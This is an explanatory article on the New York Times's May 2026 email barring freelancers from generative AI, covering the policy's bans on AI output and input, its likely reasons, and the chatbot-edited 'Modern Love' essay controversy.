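# The New York Times's May 2026 reminder to freelancers not to use generative AI

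## The May 2026 email and its background

On Tuesday, 12 May 2026, *The New York Times* emailed all of its freelancers to remind them that the work they submit must be human work and that they may not use generative AI to produce or alter any of it. Freelancers are outside contributors whom the paper pays by the piece or assignment, including writers, photographers, and audio and video journalists. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound from a prompt, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Midjourney. Susan Wessling, the paper's standards editor, signed the email. It followed an awkward spring in which the Times dealt publicly with a personal essay that its author had edited with chatbots, a book review containing another critic's words, and an invented quotation in a staff reporter's article.

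Wessling's central rule was that writing and visuals "must be the product of human creativity and craft". Freelancers may not submit anything with content "generated, modified or enhanced by gen-A.I. tools", or any material that they have put into such a tool. So a writer who pastes a finished draft into a chatbot to ask whether the ending works can't submit that draft, even if she changes nothing. Wessling made exceptions for "high-level brainstorming" and, with written approval, for reporting on the tools themselves. For everything else, she told freelancers to read all of a longer document, the "Newsroom and Opinion Policy on Freelancers' Use of Generative A.I. Tools".

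Two journalists made the email public. In *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers About AI*, on the technology news site Futurism, Maggie Harrison Dupré quoted from the email and the linked policy and put questions to the Times. Karyn Pugliese posted the full email in her newsletter, in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, with screenshots of the policy because the Times had shared it as a file whose text she could not copy. Neither gave a calendar date; Harrison Dupré wrote "on Tuesday" and Pugliese "this morning". *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the *Columbia Journalism Review* of Friday, 15 May, also dates the email to Tuesday, and other outlets were writing about it by the 13th, so it must have been sent on the 12th.

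### A form letter with a new top

Three paragraphs of the email covered AI. About twice as many covered older matters: conflicts of interest, undisclosed ties to people in a story, partisan behavior on social media, and free travel, which the Times restricts more than many publications do. Wessling opened by calling the email a "periodic reminder" about newsroom ethics.

Good evidence supports this description. Poynter (2010) published a reminder that Philip B. Corbett, then the editor in charge of standards, sent to freelance writers on 15 March 2010. It already had the passages on the freelance contract, free travel and conflicts of interest, some of them word for word as Wessling sent them sixteen years later. Corbett was still sending the reminder in December 2017, when Splinter's *The New York Times Demands Its Freelancers Follow Its Bad Social Media* reproduced that year's version in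 full. By then he had added a paragraph on social media; the Times had introduced a social media policy for its own newsroom two months earlier. The 2026 email keeps that paragraph almost unchanged and puts AI first.

A few smaller edits widened the audience. Corbett wrote in 2010 to "all freelance writers", while Wessling named photographers and audio and video journalists. Corbett told people with doubts to ask their editor, and Wessling changed this to their "editor, art director or producer". A rule about AI needs to cover this wider group because software can make pictures as easily as text.

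The Times has also given similar explanations for these emails. When Adweek's *New York Times Sends Friendly Ethical Reminder to Freelancers* covered one of Corbett's mailings, a spokeswoman said it was "a general reminder" and nothing special. Another spokeswoman gave Splinter nearly the same answer in 2017.

### Whether the errors prompted it

Harrison Dupré asked the Times whether such a reminder was normal and whether it was related to the recent AI scandals. The paper replied that it would "regularly provide updated guidance to freelancers" and that in this case it had wanted to be clear about its AI policies. It did not say whether the reminder was related to the scandals.

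CJR's column goes further, reporting that a Times spokesperson said the letter was unrelated to recent events. But the statement it quotes in support is the same sentence the Times had given Futurism, which contains no denial. The spokesperson may have said more than CJR printed, or the columnist may have read a denial into a vague answer. Either way, the denial rests on a paraphrase. The columnist plainly found the explanation unconvincing. She also thought the timing odd because the paper's Canada bureau chief, who is on staff, had made the most recent error, and an email to freelancers did nothing about that.

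The older reminders make it very plausible that the Times would have sent some email of this kind in 2026 anyway, but they don't explain why it went out in May or why AI was at the top. The 2017 reminder was also a routine mailing with a new paragraph on a subject that had recently become sensitive at the paper. The 2026 email may likewise have reflected the editors' current concerns, but that is a guess about motive, and the Times has not said that the errors led to the email.

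The paper might also have wanted to clarify its earlier guidance. In March, when readers first accused the author of the personal essay, the Times responded by pointing to its AI policy and ethics handbook. As Harrison Dupré reported in *New York Times Accused of Running AI-Generated Article*, the handbook asks for disclosure where "we make substantial use of generative AI". A freelancer could fairly have read that as allowing AI help as long as she disclosed it, an interpretation that Wessling's email rules out.

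### From "reminder" to "warning"

The coverage was sharper than the email. Harrison Dupré's headline has a "Stern Warning", although her first sentence keeps the phrase "periodic reminder" and says only that it came "after" a string of controversies. A day later, Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) retold her story with several changes. It said the controversies had "prompted" the email, citing Futurism. It also said the email listed forbidden products such as Gemini, Claude and Midjourney, but the text that Pugliese posted names no products, and the list comes from the linked policy. Finally, it called the recipients "freelance staff", although they are not staff.

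In May 2026, Wessling presented the Times's AI policy for freelancers as one already in force, not as a new ban. She called it "formalized", which suggests that the Times had at some point turned a looser rule into a written document, but she didn't say when.

The same drift has occurred on subjects other than AI. In 2017, Splinter ran a headline saying that the Times would cut freelancers who didn't meet its demands, though the Times described its email as periodic.

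### Why generative AI causes trouble in journalism

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The program writes an answer by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers train it further to make its answers useful, and many products can now search the web as they write. But the basic procedure does not check sentences against the facts, so a false statement is as fluent as a true one. Producing such false statements is usually called hallucination, which CJR explained in *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights* as producing information that sounds plausible but is false. How often it happens depends on the tool and the subject.

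Quotations are a particular hazard because news writing is full of them, and a program that imitates news writing will readily put quotation marks around a sentence nobody spoke, even if the reporter didn't ask for a quotation. In the Canadian case, the tool had summarized a politician's views and then "rendered" the summary as his words, according to the Times's note, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Something similar happened at the technology site Ars Technica earlier in 2026. Frank Landymore recounts in *New York Times Has Published Extensive AI-Generated Articles* that a senior reporter there had a chatbot summarize his notes, took an invented quotation from the result, and lost his job. The reporter said he had not used AI to write the article. In both cases the error arose during research, before drafting began.

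The opposite failure is text that is too close to a source. A language model can reproduce stretches of its training text, and a chatbot with web access can fetch a page and repeat its phrasing in an answer. The second route seems to explain the book review. The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied* reports that the tool went online and took passages from a review in *The Guardian*. The Times told readers only that the tool had "incorporated material" from that review into the draft. In either case, the user sees what looks like new prose, with no sign of where it came from. As the newsletter The Handbasket (2026) pointed out, the user cannot know which parts the program has paraphrased and which it has copied.

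### Freelancers, staff and the ethics rules

Staff journalists are employees, with a salary, benefits and, at the Times, a union. Freelancers work under contract, and the paper's main leverage over them is that it can stop offering assignments. Editors also see less of how freelancers work. Landymore makes this point about opinion pages, where many writers are not professional journalists and nobody at the paper watches the drafting.

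The Times nonetheless applies its ethics rules to both staff and freelancers "as far as possible", and the freelance contract requires freelancers to follow them. Corbett and Wessling both gave the reason that readers do not distinguish between the two groups. A reader who finds a made-up quotation in the Times blames the Times, whether a staff member or a freelancer wrote it. Both editors added that people often take a freelancer for a "Times journalist" even between assignments, especially when her social media profile mentions the paper. In 2010 Corbett explained that a company may offer a writer free trips or gifts in the hope of kinder coverage in the Times, even if the writer is working for someone else at the time.

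Freelancers have long objected to this. Mediaite's *NYT Instructs Freelancers To Behave As If They Are Full-Time* criticized an earlier reminder because the paper expected people who received no benefits to behave like staff. Pugliese ended her post on the 2026 email with a similar complaint, that the Times pays freelancers "pocket lint" while holding them to the rules for staff.

She has a point about conflicts of interest, but the AI rules are stricter for freelancers than for staff. The Times told Futurism that in-house journalists have separate guidelines and a set of approved tools. It had opened those tools to the newsroom more than a year earlier, as Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools* (2025) described. The argument from what readers can see therefore supports a common standard of accuracy, but it can't by itself explain why a staff reporter may use an AI tool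 and a freelancer may not.

### Timeline

Some of the dates around the email are uncertain. In March, Harrison Dupré dated the personal essay to November 2025, but in her later interview with its author, *We Talked to a Writer Accused of Publishing An AI-Generated Essay*, she dated it to October. Her report on the email puts the paper's break with the book reviewer in April, but the editors' note telling readers of a serious fault in his review is dated 30 March. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* dates the article with the invented quotation to 14 April, while the Times's own correction gives 15 April. These are presumably the online and print dates. The last entry uses the date when Andrew Deck (2026) drew attention to the restriction in *The New York Times prohibits Adobe Photoshop 2027 for freelance photographers* at Nieman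 Lab, a site that covers journalism.

- October or November 2025: The Times publishes Kate Gilgan's essay about losing custody of her son in its "Modern Love" column.
- 6 January 2026: The Times publishes Alex Preston's review of the novel *Watching Over Her*, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*.
- March 2026: Becky Tuch of Lit Mag News writes on X that Gilgan's essay reads like AI output; Gilgan later says that she used chatbots to plan and edit it.
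- 30 March 2026: The Times adds the editors' note to Preston's review; it cuts ties with him at about the same time.
- 7 April 2026: Axios, in *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* (2026), reports the complaint by the Guild, the union that represents Times journalists.
- 14 April 2026: The Times publishes an article by its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, with an invented quotation from the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre.
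- 1 May 2026: The Times corrects that article.
- 12 May 2026: Wessling emails the reminder to all freelancers.
- 24 November 2026: Nieman Lab notes that the Times has told freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027; the worry, according to Editor and Publisher's *New York Times tells photographers to avoid latest Photoshop over AI concerns*, is that its AI features could affect images without the user realizing.

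## What the freelancer policy forbids and allows

Wessling's email contains two bans that are easy to confuse. The first forbids freelancers to submit anything that an AI tool has written, altered or touched up. The second forbids them to put their drafts, notes or other copyrighted work into such a tool, even if they don't use the result. A writer can break either ban without breaking the other. If she asks a chatbot for an opening paragraph and uses it, she breaks only the first. Pasting in an interview transcript to get a summary for her own reading breaks only the second, because she has given the transcript to an AI company but submitted nothing the chatbot wrote.

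Pugliese's copy of the email has both bans and the exceptions in Wessling's own words, but it is only a summary, and Wessling warned that it "does not cover all the elements" of the policy. The wording of three passages from the longer document comes only from quotations in Harrison Dupré's article: a sentence against using AI to help write "any part of a story", a list of prohibited kinds of help, and a list of products. Neither journalist gave a date for the policy. The rest of the policy may well resolve questions that the email and these passages leave open.

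### The ban on output

The email's phrase "generated, modified or enhanced" sets no minimum amount of AI use. One sentence rephrased by a chatbot makes a 2,000-word article unacceptable, even if the writer discloses it.

The policy bars freelancers from using AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing. Most of these verbs apply to text that already exists, so a freelancer can't defend herself by saying that she wrote the piece and only had the software tidy it. Both freelancers in the spring's controversies said something like this. Alex Preston, the book reviewer, told TheWrap that he had used an "A.I. editing tool improperly on a draft I had written". Kate Gilgan, the "Modern Love" essayist, told Harrison Dupré that chatbots had generated no more of her essay than an editor would have.

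The list covers chatbots (Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity), image generators (Adobe Firefly, DALL-E and Midjourney) and one search product, Google AI Overviews, which are the summaries that Google places above its search results. Firefly is an awkward case because Adobe builds it into Photoshop, so a photographer may come across it in a program she has long used. The Times's later restriction on Photoshop 2027 deals with a similar problem. In the quoted text the word "like" comes before each group, so these are examples, and a freelancer can't assume that an unlisted product is acceptable.

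### The ban on input

Wessling stated this ban twice. She first said that freelancers must not submit material that "has been input into these tools". She then said that they should not put anything they mean to use in their Times work, or any other copyrighted work, into these tools, "whether in draft or published form".

The difference matters to anyone who revises heavily. Suppose a writer pastes her second draft into a chatbot, reads the comments and starts again from a blank page. She never put the version she submits into the tool, so it arguably meets the condition on finished work, but she broke the rule about conduct by pasting in the earlier draft. That rule also covers notes, recordings and documents that will never appear in the paper.

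Wessling used "must not" for submitting and "should not" for entering. The difference probably matters little, since she also told freelancers to follow every provision of the policy.

The copyright rule is broad. Almost all recent writing is under copyright, including the freelancer's own articles for other magazines, and Wessling did not limit the rule to Times assignments. Taken literally, it means someone who writes for the Times twice a year could never paste a magazine article into ChatGPT for a summary, even while working for another client that encourages it. She presumably didn't mean to go that far, but she didn't put a limit in the email.

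### Stated and likely reasons

Wessling's email gives very little of the reasoning behind the Times's rules, so most of it has to be inferred. By contrast, the N.Y.U. Law Review's *NYULR AI Author Policy* (2026) has a separate section on the principles behind its requirements, "for readers interested in our reasoning".

Originality is the clearest stated reason for the output ban. Wessling wrote that freelancers' submissions must consist "solely of their original reporting, writing and other work". The Times had also given a reason in March, when a spokesperson told TheWrap that "reliance on A.I. and inclusion of unattributed work by another writer" was a serious violation of the paper's integrity and standards. The spokesperson named both faults together, so it's hard to tell whether relying on AI would have been a serious violation by itself.

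Accuracy must be part of it too, although Wessling mentioned it only in a later paragraph about journalists in general. In *How Transparent Should I Be About AI?*, Navaroli (2026) gives a small example of the risk. While outlining her first technology ethics column for CJR, she half remembered reading about a tech journalist who had trained a language model on their own blog. She searched Google, and the AI Overview supported her memory. When she asked Gemini for a source, it couldn't provide one, and she cut the claim. If she had stopped at the AI Overview, her fact-check would have made her more confident of a false memory.

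The policy also has a commercial reason, which the Times has not given. The law firm Reed Smith's *Could newsrooms' adoption of AI tools erode their copyright protection?* explains that AI-assisted news copy may be copyrightable in general, but that copyright does not cover the parts AI generated. Other publishers could copy those parts freely. The Times makes its money by selling and licensing its articles, and it would often not know which sentences in a freelancer's work were unprotected.

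The input ban refers to copyright but not confidentiality, though confidentiality is a likely reason for it too. According to eWeek, the Times warned its own reporters about putting copyrighted material and confidential source information into AI tools, and about using models it had not approved. Freelancers' notes can contain similar confidential information, and freelancers would normally use personal accounts, with terms the Times did not negotiate.

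The paper's copyright suit makes the input ban easier to understand. The Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for training language models on its articles, and it wants "billions of dollars in statutory and actual damages", as Nieman Lab's *The New York Times will let reporters use AI tools* (2025) reported. It later sued Perplexity too. The paper's publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, said in a June 2026 speech (*New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news*) that the complaint covers both the training of the models and the continuing use of Times journalism in the companies' products. By then the litigation had been going for two and a half years and had cost the Times more than $20 million.

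AI companies may keep what users type and train on it, depending on the product and the settings. A freelancer who pastes an unpublished Times article into ChatGPT could therefore be giving OpenAI free access to the kind of material the Times is in court to protect. In 2023, the Times had already changed its terms of service to forbid scraping its website without prior written consent, according to Popular Science's *The New York Times is the latest to go to battle*.

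The Times allows some transfers of its work to AI companies. Sulzberger mentioned that it has signed licensing deals, and Semafor reported that staff may use OpenAI's models through the company's account if the legal department approves. The Times seems to want control over the terms, which it loses when a freelancer pastes a draft into her own account. This is an inference, and Wessling did not mention the lawsuit.

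### Everyday cases

Pasting a draft into a chatbot for criticism plainly breaks the input ban. A grammar tool that rewrites whole sentences with generative AI breaks it too, because the tool has to read the draft, and its suggestions are also the kind of editing the policy forbids with the words "clean up" and "rephrase." The quoted passages cover such tools without naming Grammarly or any similar product.

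A traditional spelling checker compares each word with a dictionary and generates nothing, so it should fall outside a rule about generative AI. Modern writing programs are harder to classify because they mix old and new features. Navaroli has never used Grammarly, but she pays attention to most of the squiggly lines in Google Docs, and she hasn't managed to turn off its autocomplete, which reminded her how to spell "chagrin". Autocomplete predicts the next words, which is also how a chatbot works, and it's unclear from the known text whether the Times would count it as generative AI.

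Other publishers have dealt with the problem in a sentence. The Seismological Society of America's *AI Guidelines* discourage AI-created text in the society's journals but exclude "spelling, grammar and referencing tools used in word-processing software" from their definition of an AI tool. Neither Wessling's email nor the quoted passages of the policy contain such an exemption. One would also help clarify whether typing a draft into a word processor with a built-in chatbot counts as putting it into an AI tool. Presumably it doesn't unless the writer uses the chatbot.

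Interview transcription is probably the unsettled case that matters most to working reporters. Transcription software is supposed to reproduce what people said, not compose anything. Neither ban applies unless the software counts as a generative AI tool, in which case the input ban forbids it completely, because a recorded interview is material for a Times story. The quoted products include no transcription service, a surprisingly large omission for an email sent to reporters and audio journalists. Navaroli lists transcription beside headline generation and summarization as a use of AI that journalists could disclose, so a careful freelancer might assume that the rule covers it. An app that also summarizes the interview is easier to judge, because summarizing is generative.

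The policy also forbids some machine translation and leaves other cases unclear. A freelancer can't paste a Portuguese court filing into ChatGPT or Claude to find out what is in it, even if nobody owns the copyright, because she intends to use the filing for a Times story. The known text doesn't make clear whether a dedicated translation service counts as generative AI. If it does, the output ban applies as well, because a quotation the service translated into English would be AI-generated text.

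The rule is also hard to apply to Google AI Overviews, because people don't choose to use them. A freelancer who looks up a senator's voting record may read the AI summary before she notices the links. Seeing the summary presumably doesn't break the rule. The sensible reading is that she must not rely on it or copy its wording into her article, and should open the sources instead.

The input ban is a bigger problem here. Searching for a suspicious quotation is a good way to find its source, but it may also send the quotation to the program that writes the summary. If the quotation is from a freelancer's own draft, she has arguably put Times material into one of the named products by checking a fact. The same thing could soon happen on the Times's own website. Tani (2026) reported in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* that the paper was testing an AI-powered search page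 on a small share of its visitors in August. A freelancer checking what the Times had already published on her subject might end up there.

Asking AI for a single word can also be a problem. Navaroli finds generative AI most useful as a thesaurus and asks ChatGPT for synonyms for words such as "cringe". She did this even for the column that describes the habit. Her questions don't include any of her draft, but if she uses an answer, the tool has helped her write part of the piece. On a strict reading, the Times couldn't accept that column from a freelancer, although it would allow a synonym from Thesaurus.com. An editor seems very unlikely ever to pursue this.

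She also once asked ChatGPT to write a LinkedIn post promoting a column, but didn't use it because she disliked the result. Times freelancers could probably do the same, because they wouldn't be submitting the post to the paper. But they couldn't paste their articles into the chatbot, because the input ban covers published work.

### Brainstorming, guidance and reporting on AI

Asking a chatbot for story angles is the one ordinary use that the email plainly allows. It has to be "high-level brainstorming", and the freelancer may not enter any of her material. For example, she can ask what newspapers tend to overlook about wildfire insurance, but she can't attach her interview notes.

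The verb "guide" in the policy's list of prohibited help causes difficulty because useful brainstorming does guide the writing. If a chatbot suggests looking at renters instead of homeowners, and the freelancer then reports on renters, the chatbot has influenced the article more than a tool that fixed her commas.

Gilgan's account of her "Modern Love" essay shows how close the two can be. She told Harrison Dupré that she had asked a chatbot to gather everything it could find online about getting an essay into the Times and to "boil this down". This looks like brainstorming, or perhaps research, and it doesn't require a draft. She also ran versions of the essay through chatbots, and after one told her that she needed "a tight story arc", she moved things around. That was guidance, and she had entered her material too. But if she had pasted in nothing and only asked what a "Modern Love" essay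 needs, the chatbot could easily have given her the same advice about the story arc, and she could have made the same changes.

The Times probably means to allow ideas about what to cover and forbid directions about how to write it, since that reading best reconciles the two clauses. The policy's list is about help with "your writing", and the word "high-level" also supports this. The suggestion about renters would then be fine, but a five-part outline would not be, even if the freelancer wrote every sentence herself. The line is still hard to follow, because people cross it without noticing when they ask for angles, choose one, and then ask what should come first. A cautious freelancer would stop using the chatbot once she had picked her subject.

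The exception for reporting on AI tools requires prior written approval from the Times. Without an exception, a journalist writing about chatbots couldn't quote one, because the quotation would be AI-generated content. Getting approval in advance may be hard for freelancers, who often find a story before they find an editor. A freelancer who notices a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, saves the conversations and then pitches the story has already done the testing. An editor could presumably approve the work in writing and ask her to repeat the tests, but the email doesn't cover this situation.

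Wessling wrote that freelancers may use AI "in limited ways, including" for these purposes. The word "including" suggests that the full policy may permit other uses, such as transcription, that she left out of the email.

### How the rule binds freelancers

The freelance contract binds freelancers to the ethics rules in the Times's handbook, Ethical Journalism. Wessling directed them to Chapter 7, which contains the provisions specific to freelancers, and told them to review the rest as well. This arrangement is much older than generative AI. The 2010 email that Poynter published links to a copy of the handbook whose file name suggests that it dates from September 2004. Freelancers at that time were also supposed to fill out a questionnaire about possible conflicts of interest when they first signed a contract, and to keep it up to date.

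Wessling wrote in the email that the contract "requires" compliance with the handbook, but she wrote only that "we expect" freelancers to read and adhere to the AI policy. The contract may mention AI, or it may bind freelancers to all the paper's policies in general terms, but the email doesn't establish either.

This could matter because the handbook is looser. The clauses that Harrison Dupré quoted ask for disclosure and require "human oversight" of any use of AI. A freelancer who had a chatbot polish one paragraph and carefully checked the result could argue that she had broken the AI policy but not the handbook. If the Times refused to pay her, she might have a case, depending on the rest of her contract.

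The argument usually wouldn't help her, because the paper presumably doesn't have to prove a breach of contract to stop giving her work. The AI paragraphs of the email name no penalty, and Wessling mentioned the loss of future assignments only in connection with social media. But the Times had dropped Preston over AI in the spring. Preston had written six reviews for the paper since 2021, according to TheWrap.

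Some writers affected by the rule have no contract with the Times yet. The "Modern Love" column takes unsolicited essays from anyone, so it puts the rule in its submission guidelines, which Gassman (2026), in *Call for Submissions*, reposted on her blog in June. One sentence in the guidelines prohibits submitting material that "has been input into or contains content generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI tools. The guidelines don't mention brainstorming, so a writer who reads only the guidelines won't learn whether she may ask a chatbot for ideas.

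## The "Modern Love" essay edited with chatbots

On 22 March 2026, Becky Tuch of Lit Mag News posted a screenshot on X of a few paragraphs from the Times's "Modern Love" column. She wrote that she didn't want to accuse writers falsely, but that the passage "reads EXACTLY like AI slop". She cited no evidence except the prose. The essay was "I Was Deemed Unfit to Be a Mother", in which Kate Gilgan, a Canadian writer, describes losing custody of her young son because of her alcoholism. Within days Gilgan told Vauhini Vara of The Atlantic that she had used chatbots on the essay, and in April she gave Harrison Dupré a longer account.

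The essay was about five months old by then. Sources date it to two different months, more often November. Landymore gives November, and so does *Why Would You Ask AI To Tell The Story*, which the sports and culture site Defector published in reply to the interview. The Times often publishes articles online before printing them, so an essay from the turn of the month could have a date in each.

### The evidence from style

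Harrison Dupré pointed out two habits in the passage that readers now associate with chatbots. One is the "not X, but Y" pattern. Gilgan describes her son's feelings as "Not hate. Not anger. Just the flat finality" of an exhausted heart, and soon afterwards writes "I didn't give up. I shifted." The other is grouping things in threes, as in "court documents and supervised visits and legal bills".

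Both devices are much older than chatbots, which learned them from human writing. Lit Hub's *Why can’t human editors identify AI?* quotes the writer Emily Hughes as saying that language models "write like that because people write like that".

"Modern Love" is also a particularly bad place to look for signs of AI writing. Dan Jones edits the column, and the writer Ann Bauer, whom he had also edited, replied to Tuch that one man had been editing it for about two decades and that "this is what he sounds like". She allowed that the essay could be AI, but to her it just sounded like a "Modern Love". The column's guidelines, as Gassman copied them, say that the paper edits essays in consultation with their writers. Some of the sentences that looked artificial may therefore be Jones's, or Gilgan's after he asked for changes. Only the draft she submitted could show whether those sentences were there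 before the editing.

Tim Requarth, a writer and scientist at New York University, is harsher about the column. He says it has relied for years on a "compressed redemption arc, therapy-speak, tidy epiphany", and he isn't sure the AI version is noticeably worse than the typical human one. If he's right, the essay could have come out much the same whether Gilgan imitated the column herself, had a chatbot imitate it, or had Jones edit her draft to fit it. Jones would also have had trouble noticing anything wrong, because an editor is least likely to question prose that already suits his taste.

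Gilgan's admission partly vindicated Tuch. But one correct guess is weak evidence that the method works. Wrong accusations are rarely exposed, because an innocent writer can only deny them. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers the case of the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert, who, innocent or not, could likewise only deny using AI. After the Times published his opinion essay on family and politics in November, the journalist Kelsey Piper found it weird that anyone could read it and "not instantly pick up that it's AI". Alpert said he wrote it himself and that it went through several rounds of revision with Times editors. He asked whether writers must now document how they work in case they have to defend themselves.

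### Five detectors

Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, ran Gilgan's whole column through Pangram, an AI detector, which is a program that estimates whether AI wrote all or part of a text. Pangram estimated that AI had generated more than 60 percent of the column. Vara then tried four other detectors. Two flagged 30 percent of the essay as likely AI-generated, one found no AI, and one indicated possible AI use but gave no percentage. Under silence7's post *How AI Is Creeping Into The New York Times* on a technology forum, one reader quoted these results from Vara's article, and another asked how a range from zero to 60 percent could be useful.

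The detector results are of some use. Four of the five programs found signs of AI, which fits Gilgan's admission, but they disagree about how much. Harrison Dupré notes that outside testers have found Pangram the most accurate of the leading detectors, and Pangram also gave the highest estimate. If AI had generated three-fifths of the essay, Gilgan's account would leave out a great deal.

The number doesn't support so strong a conclusion, though. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told Vara that the share of AI material in a text is hard to estimate with certainty, according to an excerpt in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026). A detector could classify an article full of AI habits as entirely AI-generated even if a person wrote some of it. The figure also isn't a probability, although Requarth repeats it as "over sixty percent likely AI-generated". All five programs analyzed the published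 essay, which Jones had already edited.

### What Gilgan says she did

Gilgan had been trying to tell this story for about fifteen years. She gave up on a memoir because it was "so full of self-pity", returned to the subject in a novel, and drew the essay from the novel. She hoped a "Modern Love" column would help her sell the book, so she had a practical reason to make the essay suit the column.

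She first asked for everything online about getting into the column, which saved her from reading through other people's advice. This step is the closest to the brainstorming that the Times permits.

She then ran her drafts repeatedly through chatbots, using them as what she called a "first reader". She had no favorite and used whatever was open on the family's laptops or her phone. Livingstone's *AI in The New York Times “Modern Love” Column* quotes a passage in which she named ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to The Atlantic as among the products she used. Each draft she entered would break the freelancer policy's input ban, regardless of the chatbot's output.

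The chatbots mostly gave Gilgan advice about tone and structure, such as the tighter story arc. She asked whether the essay sounded "too histrionic" and whether she was only making a case that her ex-husband was the problem. She also told The Atlantic she had asked for help staying on topic within a paragraph. The policy's words "guide" and "improve" cover all of this, even if Gilgan typed every change herself.

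Her account of the wording is less clear. She told The Atlantic that she had not copied and pasted any language from an AI model, and Harrison Dupré that she had not used AI to generate "new ideas". But she also told The Atlantic that she had wanted "correction". She compared AI to a human editor, who will "rewrite a sentence or two", shift the wording and put in some synonyms without inventing a new sentence, and said that "it was the same with this". Taken literally, this means that chatbots reworded some of her sentences and she used the results, in which case the verbs "edit" and "rephrase" and the ban on output would also apply. She may have meant the comparison loosely. Under the policy, it makes no difference whether she pasted a chatbot's phrase or retyped it.

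Gilgan asked her Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor the same kind of questions while she was writing, and said a chatbot was almost like having the sponsor on her phone at all times. Nothing in the known text of the policy stops a freelancer from showing a draft to a friend, so a freelancer could take advice from a sponsor that the policy forbids her to get from ChatGPT.

Gilgan's first request may have shaped the essay most, though it comes closest to being allowed. It gave her an idea of what a "Modern Love" essay should be before the chatbots saw her drafts. In a similar case, Requarth gives journalists one of two AI-written reports on collagen supplements, both based on the same studies. One report opens with the positive findings and the other with the industry's funding of the research, and the journalists come away with different stories in mind. They could then write every word themselves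 and pass any detector, while a reporter who did her own research and had AI tidy her prose would get flagged.

### Whether the rule applied to her

These are the rules as the Times stated them in May 2026. The date of the freelancer policy is unknown, so it may not have applied to Gilgan when she wrote the essay. By June 2026, the "Modern Love" guidelines banned AI-assisted submissions in almost the same words as Wessling's email, so the Times may have added that ban at about the time of the email.

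The essay probably reached the column in spring 2025. The column takes submissions from March through June and from September through December, and tries to respond within three or four months. If it kept the same calendar in 2025, an essay published in October or November had most likely arrived by the end of June. That timing also fits Gilgan's recollection that she finished the first draft of the novel about a year before the interview.

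The ethics handbook's request to disclose "substantial use" may have been the closest thing to a rule for her. But it covers what "we" at the Times should tell readers, and a first-time contributor might not have taken it as an instruction to tell her editor about ChatGPT. Repeatedly running an essay through several chatbots could well count as substantial, but the passage the Times cited doesn't define the word.

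The Times said little about the case. In March it told Harrison Dupré that its journalism "is inherently a human endeavor", that this would not change, and that it was "consistently assessing best practices for our newsroom". It didn't say whether the essay broke a rule or whether Jones had known about the chatbots. The accusation was still unproven then, and Harrison Dupré's April article, which includes Gilgan's admissions, has no newer statement from the paper. The article also mentions no penalty for Gilgan, though it notes that the Times had cut ties with its book reviewer. One likely reason for the difference is that the review contained another writer's sentences, which nobody has accused Gilgan of using.

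### Is a chatbot like an editor?

Gilgan said in her defense that AI generated content for her "no more so than an editor would". She also compared it to a thesaurus, and to using a typewriter instead of a computer. Harrison Dupré objected that no earlier tool could write a whole text or transform one so drastically. Gilgan agreed that AI could do all of it for a lazy writer, but said she hoped never to get that lazy.

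The defense rests on how Gilgan used the chatbot, while the objection is about what a chatbot can do. Her chat logs could show whether she used it only as an editor. Without them, readers have to rely on her memory and her judgment of her own prose.

Landymore doubts that judgment. He thinks a writer who keeps consulting a chatbot will inevitably pick up its style, so he finds Gilgan's distinction between a "collaborative editor" and a "content generator" weak. Gilgan had reread her earlier pieces to see whether AI had changed her voice, and decided that her writing had only "matured". Requarth describes an experiment that makes her conclusion less reassuring. More than 2,500 people wrote short essays with AI assistants that had a built-in political bias. Their opinions moved toward the bias, most of them didn't notice, and warning them didn't help. The experiment measured opinions, not style,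 so it supports Landymore only indirectly.

A better check would be to run a detector on Gilgan's earlier essays, which date back to 2017, before ChatGPT existed. Harrison Dupré did this with Alpert's work. Pangram classified his articles from the 2010s as entirely human-written and flagged over 90 percent of the text in several of his 2026 pieces as apparently AI-generated. Alpert said his writing had evolved.

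*Defector* objects to comparing a chatbot to a human editor. It argues that an editor suggests changes because she thinks they will make the piece better, while a chatbot works from patterns in other people's writing. Gilgan had used hers to tailor the essay to one editor's taste, so in *Defector*'s view the help was bound to make the essay less her own.

This overstates what she did. *Defector* says she used chatbots to digest earlier columns and detect Jones's preferences, but she told Harrison Dupré that she was looking for advice on getting published. Writers have always studied the places they want to write for, and by Bauer's account Jones edits people toward his own sound anyway. Still, a good editor will sometimes defend an odd sentence because it's odd, while a chatbot asked to get an essay into "Modern Love" is likely to suggest something more typical.

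A simpler difference is that the Times knows what its own editor changed. Jones works for the Times and consults the writer about his edits, but he receives a chatbot's changes in a draft he assumes is hers. If Gilgan had told him about the chatbots' changes, most of this difference would disappear, though the freelancer policy would still forbid the essay.

Livingstone, who writes personal essays herself, is less concerned with who chose the words. She thinks a personal essay gets its value from the writer's struggle with her own memory, and that Gilgan handed some of that struggle to chatbots. Her example is an essay she wrote about an abortion she had as a teenager. She meant to make a straightforward political point about having no regrets. As she wrote, the memory became mixed with later years of failed fertility treatment and the joy of having a child. She still had no regrets, but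 the essay took months and was no longer simple. She says AI would have helped her polish the version she had planned.

Livingstone finds the same fault in Gilgan's essay. When Gilgan's twelve-year-old son says he doesn't love her and doesn't want to see her again, Gilgan moves straight on to her recovery and describes it in general terms. Livingstone thinks the best parts are specific, such as Gilgan reading him "Franklin the Turtle" books, a detail no chatbot could have known. But the fault isn't good evidence of AI use. Livingstone admits that her own first drafts rarely go deep enough, and that Gilgan had to fit decades into about 1,500 words.

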